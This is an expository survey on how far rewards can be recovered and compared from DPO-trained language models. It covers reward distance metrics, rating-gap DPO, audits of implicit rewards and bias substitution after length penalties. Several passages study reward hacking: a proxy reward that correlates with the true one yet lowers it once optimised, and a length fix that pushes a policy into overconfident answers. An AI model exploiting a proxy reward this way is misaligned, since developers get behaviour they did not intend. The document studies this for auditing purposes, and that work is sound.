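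Some datasets record only the difference between two ratings. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add these rating gaps to ordinary preference pairs. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, uses the loss

−log σ(β · Δ) + (rating gap − β · Δ)²/(2v)

where Δ is the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and v is the variance of the errors in the rating gaps. The second term fixes the scale, since it pulls β · Δ towards a number measured in rating points. It can't fix the offset, because adding the same amount to both ratings leaves their gap unchanged.

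Rating gaps help most when one response is much better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the worse response about once in 1,100 comparisons if the reward gap is 7, and about once in 22,000 if it is 10. It would take thousands of comparisons to distinguish those gaps using choices alone, while an accurate rating gap shows the difference directly. The usual bound on DPO's error grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and Viano and colleagues prove that accurate rating gaps avoid this growth.

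The loss assumes that ratings and preferences use the same units. Suppose people prefer a response 80% of the time and its rating is 2.773 points higher. The first term is lowest at β · Δ = 1.386, and the second at 2.773. An annotator noise scale of 2 rating points would reconcile these values, so ratings and preferences together can identify a scale that neither preferences nor policies can identify alone.

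Another of their methods, RDPO, changes the reward itself. It trains towards a policy proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β + r̂(x, y)/β′)

where r̂ is the rating and β′ sets its weight. If the ratings equal the true rewards and β′ = β, every log-ratio gap is twice as large as it would be after ordinary DPO. An auditor who didn't know about the extra term would conclude that the rewards were twice their true size. In tests with three starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model, with ML-RDPO second. Those results concern the quality of the responses and don't show whether the log ratios recover the true reward.

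Comparisons across prompts can supply what rating gaps lack. An annotator might see a response y₁ to prompt x₁ and a response y₂ to prompt x₂, and judge which is the better answer to its own prompt. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with a noise scale of 1, the log-odds of choosing y₁ are

β · [ℓ(x₁, y₁) − ℓ(x₂, y₂)] + β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂)

The auditor knows the log ratios, so if β is also known, they can calculate the difference between the two offsets from how often people make each choice. In the earlier example, two prompts have the same four responses, and the second prompt's rewards are 3 higher. The log ratios of aa are equal for the two prompts, but people would prefer the second prompt's aa 95.3% of the time. The log-odds of 95.3% are 3, which is the difference between the offsets.

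Linking n prompts requires at least n − 1 such pairs of responses, each with enough judgments to estimate a frequency. One constant shared by all prompts then remains unknown, and a single absolute rating would fix it. Comparing every prompt with one common prompt is better than linking them in a long chain, where errors accumulate.

The instructions should also tell annotators whether to judge how good a response is for its prompt or how much they would value having it at all. A perfect answer to a trivial question could be preferred under the first instruction but not the second. Each instruction gives a consistent set of prompt offsets, but for different rewards.

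## Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Two rewards can have the same optimal policy and still look almost unrelated if we compare their values directly. In the four-response example, the reward given only at the end and the log-ratio reward are equivalent, but their correlation across the six possible token choices is 0.21.

Prompt offsets cause the same kind of error when a comparison pools several prompts. Suppose again that two prompts have the same four responses and that the second prompt's rewards are 3 higher. The implicit rewards are the same for both prompts. Over all eight responses, the correlation between the implicit and true rewards is only 0.36, although the two rewards are equivalent. Offsets can also make rewards that disagree look similar. If we flip the sign of the example's rewards before adding the offsets of 0 and 3, the new reward reverses the ranking of each prompt's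 responses, yet its correlation with the true reward is 0.74.

The general remedy is to replace each reward with a canonical form shared by every reward in its equivalence class, divide out the scale, and then measure the distance. Researchers developed three such methods for robots and simulated environments, and the methods differ mainly in the canonical form they use.

### EPIC: averaging over unrelated states

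Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. A reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the state, the action and the next state, and its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution. When we add the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, the first average contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second contributes +Φ(s), which cancel the shaping term. The remaining terms involve only the average potential and sum to zero.

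EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It also limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A, its loss under R_A is at most

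16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ is a measure of the reward's overall size. K is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound assumes discounting and is infinite at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models. It also concerns policies trained without a KL penalty.

The main experiment used a simulated maze in which an agent has to get around a wall. A reward learned by regression was at a distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and one learned from preferences was at 0.069. Policies trained on these rewards had average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them had average returns of −27 and −31. The distances also separated good rewards from bad ones after the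 researchers moved the wall.

Gleave and colleagues also tried measuring distance by correlating the total rewards of whole episodes. In a task with varying starting positions, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 by this method and below 0.001 by EPIC. Pooling prompts without removing their offsets is the same error, because a prompt is a starting state.

### DARD: staying near possible transitions

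Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it asks for the reward of transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has seen nothing like this in training, so its answer is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, raised this objection and proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. Its transformation is

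C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. Only the last average still includes impossible transitions, from S′ to S″, and for a robot these are at least between nearby states.

In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182). But the policy trained on the preference reward scored only 33 points, while the policy trained on the regression reward scored 82. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works poorly if neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

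### STARC: bounds in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticised both methods in *STARC*. EPIC's bound on the loss scales with the size of the reward function, which can be very large even if the best and worst policies earn almost the same return. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. DARD's transformation can make changes to a reward other than shaping, applying it twice can give a different result from applying it once, and DARD has no proven bound on the loss. The last average in the transformation also makes DARD sensitive to rewards for impossible transitions, so it can give a positive distance to two rewards that are identical on every possible transition.

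STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. Its canonical form must be linear in the reward. It must also remove both shaping and any change that leaves an action's average reward the same. One choice is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)]

where S′ is the actual next state, and V^π(s) is the average future reward from s under any fixed policy π. We then divide c(R) by its norm, which removes the scale, and measure the distance d between the results.

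Write J₁(π) for the average return of π under R₁. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, which some pair of policies reaches. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The constants depend on the environment, however, and nothing ensures that they are moderate for a set of responses as large as a language model's.

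Skalse and colleagues tested the methods on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the canonical form above. In a continuous robot-arm task, STARC ordered four rewards as expected, but its estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 instead of zero, probably because the estimate adds up absolute differences, so noise can only increase it. When estimating such a distance from samples, it therefore helps to include a pair of rewards known to be equivalent, to see what estimate a true distance of zero produces.

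### Why text needs a different canonical form from EPIC's

The DARD paper's objection to EPIC is especially strong for text. Each text that begins with a given prompt, except the prompt alone, can be reached only from the same text without its last token. If there are N such texts, finished or unfinished and including the prompt, only N − 1 of the N² ordered pairs are possible transitions. That is 6 of 49 pairs in the example, and about one in 10¹¹³ for the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues.

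EPIC needs the reward for going from "b" to "aa", which a language model doesn't define. We could ignore the next state and use the reward of the random token A in state s, but then the shaping doesn't cancel, because the potential after A depends on which token A is. In the example, with both tokens equally likely, this shortcut gives a distance of 0.31 between the two equivalent rewards. DARD has the same problem, since its last average also includes the step from "b" to "aa".

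STARC's canonical form needs only possible transitions. In text it becomes r(s, a) + V^π(s′) − V^π(s), the token's advantage under a fixed policy with no KL penalty. With the uniform reference as π, the example gives:

| Text so far | Next token | Reward only at the end | β × log ratio | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt) | a | 0 | 0.405 | 0.520 |
| (prompt) | b | 0 | −0.693 | −0.520 |
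| a | a | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.347 |
| a | b | 0.693 | −0.405 | −0.347 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation rises from 0.21 to 1, so the distance is zero. Skalse and colleagues assume a discount factor below 1, but the shaping also cancels without discounting because every response ends.

The log-ratio reward is free of shaping, but it isn't a good enough canonical form because it isn't linear in the reward. If the developers double the rewards and leave β at 1, the log ratio of a first "a" rises from 0.405 to 0.598, while that of a first "b" falls from −0.693 to −1.705. Comparing token log ratios would therefore show a small difference between a reward and its double.

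V^π takes a lot of computation to estimate. For a language model, estimating it at every token of a 500-token response, with eight continuations per token, would take 4,000 continuations. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing V^π can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. Their method stays closer to EPIC and adds further averages to make it less sensitive to transitions missing from the sample.

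### Comparing whole responses

If the split between tokens doesn't matter, it is much cheaper to compare the total rewards of whole responses. Choose a distribution μ(y|x) over responses to each prompt, and subtract each prompt's average reward:

r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) − E_μ[r(x, y′)]

This is STARC's canonical form with a whole response as a single action. Treat the second reward r′ the same way, and compute

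ρ = E[r_c · r′_c] / √(E[r_c²] · E[r′_c²])

where the averages run over prompts and over responses from μ. The distance is again √((1 − ρ)/2).

In the example, take r and 2r + 5 with uniform μ:

| Response | r | r, centred | 2r + 5 | 2r + 5, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.386 | 0.866 | 7.773 | 1.733 |
| ab | 0.693 | 0.173 | 6.386 | 0.347 |
| ba | 0 | −0.520 | 5 | −1.040 |
| bb | 0 | −0.520 | 5 | −1.040 |

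Centring removes the 5, and multiplying by 2 doesn't change the correlation, so the distance is zero. But the two rewards have the same optimal policy only if β doubles along with the reward. To compare rewards at a fixed β, we can skip the normalisation and use the average squared difference between the centred rewards.

Centring is suitable for comparing training objectives, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski showed that it is not suitable for choosing responses across prompts. They also found that its effect depended on which model wrote the responses used to compute the average.

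### The distribution decides which disagreements count

Equivalent rewards are at distance zero under every μ. For other rewards, the distance depends on how often μ produces the responses on which they disagree.

Suppose the reference policy gives aa, ab and ba a probability of 0.3333 each, and bb only 0.0001. A second reward matches the true one except that it gives bb 10 instead of 0. With β = 1, the best policy for the second reward outputs bb 49% of the time.

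| Responses drawn from | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| the reference policy | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| an equal mixture of the two policies | −0.46 | 0.86 |
| the policy trained on the second reward | −0.76 | 0.94 |

These rewards would appear nearly identical if compared on the reference's responses, but training on the second one lowers the average true reward from 0.693 to 0.509.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as a case where a proxy reward correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, but training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In one test, they used a small language reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Training without a penalty reduced the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. The true reward rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and to 16.9 with a χ² divergence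 penalty.

They also prove how much a correlation can guarantee. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the average of π/π_base over responses from the new policy π, minus one. In the example, χ² is about 2,358, almost entirely because of bb. The proxy gain is 8.145 and the square root is 8.465, so the true reward can fall by up to 0.325 standard deviations. The actual fall is almost exactly that. Even a correlation of 0.98 guarantees little once a policy has moved this far. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this result by training a policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy.

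Gleave and colleagues had seen the same problem in their maze. They designed a false reward, Mirage, that matched the true one except near a spot that agents rarely visit, where Mirage was larger than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and 0.00005 on expert behaviour, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. They recommend measuring the distance on data that covers a broad range of plausible transitions. For language models, this suggests including responses from the reference policy and from policies trained on each reward.

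### One scale for all prompts, or one for each

The correlation above pools the centred rewards of all prompts, so it removes a single global scale. Another option is to compute a separate correlation for each prompt and average the resulting distances, which removes one scale per prompt.

Suppose r′ equals r on one prompt and 10r on another, and both prompts have the example's four responses. The per-prompt distance is zero, but the pooled correlation is 0.77, which gives a pooled distance of 0.34.

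The pooled version tests whether one change of β would give the two rewards the same optimal policy on every prompt, which is the relevant question if the developers used a single KL coefficient. The per-prompt version tests whether the relative sizes of the gaps within each prompt are the same under both rewards, even if each prompt needs its own β. This is more useful for models trained with GRPO, which gives every prompt its own scale. Prompts with large reward gaps dominate the pooled correlation, while the per-prompt average counts every prompt equally, including those where all responses are about equally good and the correlation is mostly noise.

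### What ranking accuracy discards

Ranking accuracy, the pair accuracy that most reward-model benchmarks report, is closely related to the response-level distance. Draw two responses to the same prompt from μ, and let δ and δ′ be the differences between their rewards under r and r′. The correlation of the centred rewards then equals

ρ = E[δ · δ′] / √(E[δ²] · E[δ′²])

Accuracy depends only on the signs of δ and δ′. Prompt offsets and positive scale factors therefore don't affect it, but neither does any other change that preserves the order of the responses.

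Two rewards with identical rankings can have different optimal policies. Here is such a pair, with a uniform reference and β = 1:

| Response | First reward | Policy | Second reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.386 | 0.50 | 2.303 | 0.50 |
| ab | 0.693 | 0.25 | 2.079 | 0.40 |
| ba | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.05 |
| bb | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.05 |

Each reward would have perfect accuracy if the other were the true reward. But ab is halfway between the best and worst responses under the first reward, and almost as good as the best under the second. Changing β can't turn one policy into the other, because it doesn't change the ratio of the gaps. The distance between the rewards under uniform μ is 0.18. Accuracy can also overstate a difference, since swapping two nearly equal responses lowers it as much as swapping the best and the worst.

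The sizes of the gaps between rewards also affect how quickly a model learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when a reward varies little across the responses the policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a version of the true reward with smaller gaps but the same ranking. The true reward rose more slowly than when they trained the model with learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Across the rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

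These results concern the speed of training, not the optimal policy. The researchers normalised the rewards first, so the differences in variance didn't come from scale alone. The same reward can also vary a lot for one starting model and little for another, so the best reward model depends on which model it trains. But if a developer only samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

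### Few applications to language models so far

Very little work seems to apply EPIC, DARD or STARC to rewards for language-model responses. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all three as especially suitable when the true rewards are available, which they rarely are for text.

The closest applications of EPIC are to models that reward an agent by comparing images with a written goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that for tasks with a fixed set of goal states, EPIC reduces to a plain correlation between the two rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between such rewards and the true ones in every environment tested.

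A smaller distance doesn't always predict better results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured EPIC distances for control rewards that designers' algorithms revised over several rounds. The revisions did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward, and closeness had almost no rank correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another). This may be partly because the transitions came only from competent policies, the kind of narrow coverage that hid Mirage.

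Studies of language reward models mostly use simpler measures. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares models by how they rank 7,530 items as answers to the same prompt. Rankings are unaffected by the offset and the scale but, like accuracy, they ignore the sizes of the gaps. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) recovers a reward from a model trained to avoid toxic text and evaluates it by classification accuracy and correlation. Developers who kept the explicit reward model used in training could compute the response-level distance with existing tools by scoring a sample of responses with that model, computing the trained policy's log ratios for the same responses, and centring both.

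## What an auditor can and cannot conclude

Suppose an auditor can query a fine-tuned model and its reference for the log-probability of any response, but doesn't know β. The developers have published neither a reward model nor their training records. If the policy is optimal for the developers' reward and the auditor has the right reference, the log ratios give r/β for every response, up to one unknown constant per prompt.

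| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers to a prompt does the reward favour? | Answerable | β is positive, so the answer with the higher log ratio has the higher reward. |
| By how much, in units of β? | Answerable | The difference between the log ratios is the reward gap divided by β. |
| By how much, in the developers' own units? | Not answerable | This requires β. |
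| Is the preference for A over B stronger than that for C over D on another prompt? | Answerable if both prompts have the same β and reward scale | Each prompt's offset cancels within its own pair. Training methods that rescale rewards for each prompt, such as GRPO, break the comparison. |
| Does the reward value one topic above another? | Answerable within a prompt, not across prompts | Answers to different prompts have different unknown offsets. |
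| Which token earned the reward? | Not answerable | A token's log ratio gives its advantage, which is the same however the developers split the reward between tokens. |
| How strong was the training pressure? | Answerable only relative to the penalty | Large rewards with a large β give the same policy as small rewards with a small β. |

An auditor can't tell whether medical or legal answers received more reward by comparing log ratios across medical and legal questions, because each prompt can have a different unknown offset. The auditor can compare the subjects using a prompt such as "Write a paragraph on any subject", since answers about both then share an offset. But even if medical answers score higher on that prompt, the same reward could give legal answers higher scores on others.

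On training pressure, the auditor in the four-response example can report a KL divergence of 0.173 from the reference and a reward gap of 1.386 · β between the best and worst responses, but cannot determine β. Even a second policy trained on the same reward would let the auditor determine only the ratio of the two policies' β coefficients.

Some audits use only reward differences and still depend on the reward scale. For example, the robustness test by Zang and colleagues measures a reward model's confidence as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Prompt offsets cancel even if a typo changes the prompt, because both responses share the new prompt. But if a typo halves a gap from 1.386 to 0.693, the confidence falls from 80% to 67%, a loss of 13 points. If all rewards were five times as large, the same typo would lower it from 99.9% to 97.0%, a loss of 3 points. An auditor who doesn't know β can avoid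 this dependence by testing the changes in the gaps themselves. The test statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, so multiplying every gap by the same number leaves it unchanged.

### Values that come from the base model

Christian and colleagues compared values by scoring different answers to the same prompt. They wrote 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. Ten open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, scored 263 words as answers. The words came from a psychological dictionary that sorts them into agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends").

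When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among each model's ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, since their top answers still included more communion words. These results use rankings within a prompt, so offsets and scale don't affect them.

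The researchers found the same pattern in the language models that developers use to build such reward models. They ranked 82 nouns by log-probability under Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, before and after instruction tuning. These rankings show which nouns each model is more likely to write, and they don't involve an implicit reward.

An implicit reward comes in only when the researchers ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Their weighted score for each token is

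½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. With the two small models, "Freedom" came first with 0.504 and "Love" second to last with −0.386. Last place went to the Markdown symbol for bold type, with −0.506, so a difference in formatting outweighed the difference in values.

To test the score, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples that answered questions about the best thing with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" or "duty". The fine-tuned model answered all nine test prompts with one of these words. The researchers then used eight different scores to compare it with the original model, and counted how many of the ten words appeared in each score's top ten.

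With the same chat formatting as in training, four of the eight scores found all ten words, but the raw log ratio did not. Without that formatting, the mixture-weighted score above and a version weighted only by the altered model's probability did best. The researchers chose the mixture-weighted score because swapping the two models changes only its sign.

This test suits a weighted score because the altered model gives the ten words a high probability. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, the log ratio would be 13.8 but the weighted score would be only 0.000007, so an auditor using the weighted score to look for rare behaviour would miss the change.

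The weighting also reintroduces the prompt offset. The table uses the earlier reference that gives ba a probability of 0.7, with the original rewards and β = 1. Adding 2 to every log ratio gives an equally valid reward, and the last column applies the weighting after this shift.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Log ratio | Weighted score | Weighted score, offset of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
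| aa | 0.1 | 0.286 | 1.050 | 0.202 | 0.588 |
| ab | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.357 | 0.043 | 0.286 |
| ba | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.336 | −0.202 | 0.998 |
| bb | 0.1 | 0.071 | −0.336 | −0.029 | 0.143 |

The responses ba and bb received the same reward, but ba has a much lower weighted score because both models generate it often. With the offset, ba moves from last place to first. The weighted score therefore measures visible differences between two models and doesn't rank responses by reward.

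This weighting affects the lists of highest- and lowest-scoring tokens and the 21 pairings of model sizes. It doesn't affect the results for the ten reward models, the log-probability rankings, or the experiments in which Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. In those experiments, with 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a second dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially. Other developers' models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method preserves more of the original language model.

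An auditor who finds that a reward model scores "Freedom" above "Love" can't assume that the annotators preferred "Freedom". Preference data leave many comparisons undetermined, and the base model influences how the reward model resolves them.

### A distribution over rewards

A single recovered reward doesn't show how many others would fit equally well. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead infer a probability distribution over rewards in *The Alignment Auditor*. They work with models they fine-tuned to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they know the true reward. The original and the fine-tuned model each continue the same prompts by about 20 tokens.

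**The first stage** infers the distribution. The reward of a text o is θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is the average of a language model's internal states over the text and θ is a list of weights. Before seeing any data, the researchers assume that each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. They then treat the fine-tuned model's text o⁺ as the winner over the original model's text o⁻, with probability

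σ(α · θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))

where α is a fixed number. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, which the researchers approximate with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

In the second stage, the researchers check how far to trust the result. They divide the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They track how much the distribution narrows and flag texts whose reward is especially uncertain.

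**The third stage** trains the original model on the average inferred reward and compares the result with training on the true classifier.

The first stage always labels the fine-tuned model's text as the winner, without anyone judging the texts, so the method learns to tell the two models apart. Given one text from each model, the correct probability that the first came from the fine-tuned model is σ of the difference between their log ratios. With a flexible enough reward, α · θ · φ(o) would therefore approach the log ratio plus a prompt offset. An auditor with log-probabilities can calculate the log ratio directly. Fixing α doesn't reveal β, because α only sets the units of the reward, and doubling it would halve the reward that fits best.

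The log-determinant of the covariance matrix, here the sum of the log variances of the weights, measures posterior width. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five sequential rounds, while accuracy on pairs was about the same (76.0% and 75.2%). Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability".

The numbers don't support that conclusion. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. So if both versions used the same pairs, the difference comes from the approximation, but if the single round used fewer, some of it comes from the amount of data.

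The log-determinant also depends on the number of weights. The internal states of Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 dimensions. If each has its own weight, a log-determinant of −897 corresponds to a typical variance of 0.65 per weight. If the prior variance was 1, most of the original uncertainty remains. The paper reports −1,285 for Llama-3.1-8B as a tighter result, but that model's states have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical variance is higher, at 0.73.

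An estimated width can be very small even when the data provide no information about the quantity it describes. Suppose that two features, such as politeness and hedging, always increase together by the same amount in the data. The comparisons then provide information only about the sum of their weights. Let the prior variance of each weight be 1, and suppose the data add 99 to each weight's precision (one over its variance when the other weight is fixed). The independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01, so the log-determinant of its covariance falls from 0 to −9.2, and the difference between the two weights appears to have a variance of 0.02. The true posterior variance of that difference is still 2, the same as before any data.

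In this example, the prior favours small weights, so it splits the credit equally between politeness and hedging, even if the developers rewarded only politeness. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. The form of the reward also determines some conclusions in advance. For instance, the reward depends on the response but not on the prompt, so it can't include prompt offsets.

The uncertainty estimates are more useful as a warning. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords and tried to detect the affected outputs. Reward variance detected them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with less than 0.6 for a toxicity score. Variance also correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. This correlation largely follows from the formula, since the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared features and grows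 as the features move away from their average.

The third stage provides the best practical evidence. Training on the reward from the first round produced nonsensical fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. From the second round on, the trained models wrote coherent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. This shows that training on the inferred reward can produce similar behaviour from the same starting model. It doesn't identify the developers' reward, because every reward with the same optimal policy would do equally well.

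### Has a bias gone or only moved?

Auditors may also have to judge repairs to a reward model. For example, if the model favours long answers, the developers might subtract a term for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that this can shift the bias to another feature, and that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule out such a shift.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an open reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. As λ rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on open questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also predicted less well whether an answer was right, with the AUC falling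 from 0.72 to 0.65.

Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. How it did so is less certain. The researchers argue that the penalty discourages hedging, which pushes the model towards confident answers. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy on its own.

The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of audit responses can reliably detect such a shift. In this example, each response has a length, a degree of confidence and a quality, each with an average of zero. The true reward is quality. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the repaired reward leaves out length. The three features are independent in the audit responses.

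The proof compares four reference policies in which length correlates differently with the other two features. When the features have normal distributions with variance 1, removing length from the reward changes the optimal policy's average confidence by minus the length–confidence correlation divided by β. Average quality changes in the same way with the length–quality correlation. With β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
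|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another feature moves |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses and all three rewards are the same in every row. Any score calculated from them is therefore also the same, including ranking accuracy and the distances EPIC and STARC. Knowing the true reward of every audit response wouldn't help. (The paper counts a change in either direction as substitution. Confidence falls in this example, but a correlation of −0.5 would make it rise.)

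The proof relies on audit responses that don't come from the reference policy, so an auditor who has the reference is better off. The paper notes that, if β is known, the auditor can sample responses from the reference and reweight them to predict what the optimal policy for the repaired reward would write. For an implicit reward, even β is unnecessary. If the auditor measures the effect of length on the log ratios and calls it g, the weight of a response is proportional to

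exp(log ratio − g · length)

because both terms are already in units of β. The estimate becomes unreliable if the new policy would favour responses that the reference rarely writes.

### Measuring reliance without the offset or the scale

The effect g in this formula is what *Reward Bias Substitution* calls linear reliance, the weight a feature receives in the linear combination that best approximates the reward on the audit responses. Prompt offsets can distort it enough to reverse its sign. Suppose that one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with rewards of 1 and 0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with rewards of 5 and 4. Within each prompt, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by 1 point. But if we pool the prompts, the reliance on length is +1.07 points per 100 tokens, because the prompt with longer answers also has higher rewards. A developer who subtracted this estimated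 effect from the reward would more than double the existing penalty on long answers.

The paper's centred reliance avoids this by subtracting each prompt's average from both the reward and the feature, so in the example it is −1 for any choice of offsets. The difference also matters for real reward models, and the paper tests a published length correction on five of them. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of those the within-prompt correlation was larger in size than before.

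Removing a feature also changes the spread of the rewards, which acts like a change in β. In one of the paper's examples, negatively correlated features had partly cancelled each other, so removing one makes the reward's root-mean-square size 26% larger. At a fixed β, this has the same effect as also multiplying β by 0.79. The researchers therefore propose rescaling the repaired reward to its original size, so that any remaining change in the policy comes from the removed feature rather than the new scale.

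These ideas extend to DPO, with the implicit reward in place of the explicit one. Token-level shaping cancels in the total reward except for a prompt offset, which doesn't affect the centred reliance. If an auditor subtracts a feature directly from the implicit reward, the impossibility proof still applies to every score unaffected by prompt offsets. The score must be unaffected by them because the implicit reward contains −β log Z(x), which depends on the reference, so the reward's average over the audit responses differs between the four rows of the table. If developers instead change DPO's loss or data and retrain, the proof doesn't carry over directly, though the researchers expect the same limit to apply.

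### A test that is sufficient

To resolve this, the auditor samples responses from the policy trained on the original reward and from the one trained on the repaired reward. The auditor then measures the change in average quality and in every unwanted feature other than the one the developers targeted. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that these changes are enough to distinguish the four outcomes in the table. The test also works for DPO with a changed loss or dataset, because it needs only the models before and after the repair.

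The proof is short because the changes define the outcomes. Obtaining the changes is harder, since someone has to measure quality independently of the reward and choose which features to track. The suggested panel includes at least length, confidence and sycophancy, tested on two or more reference policies. A good result supports only the claim of "no substitution within the measured panel". The test also compares averages, so it can miss a feature that becomes more extreme in both directions.

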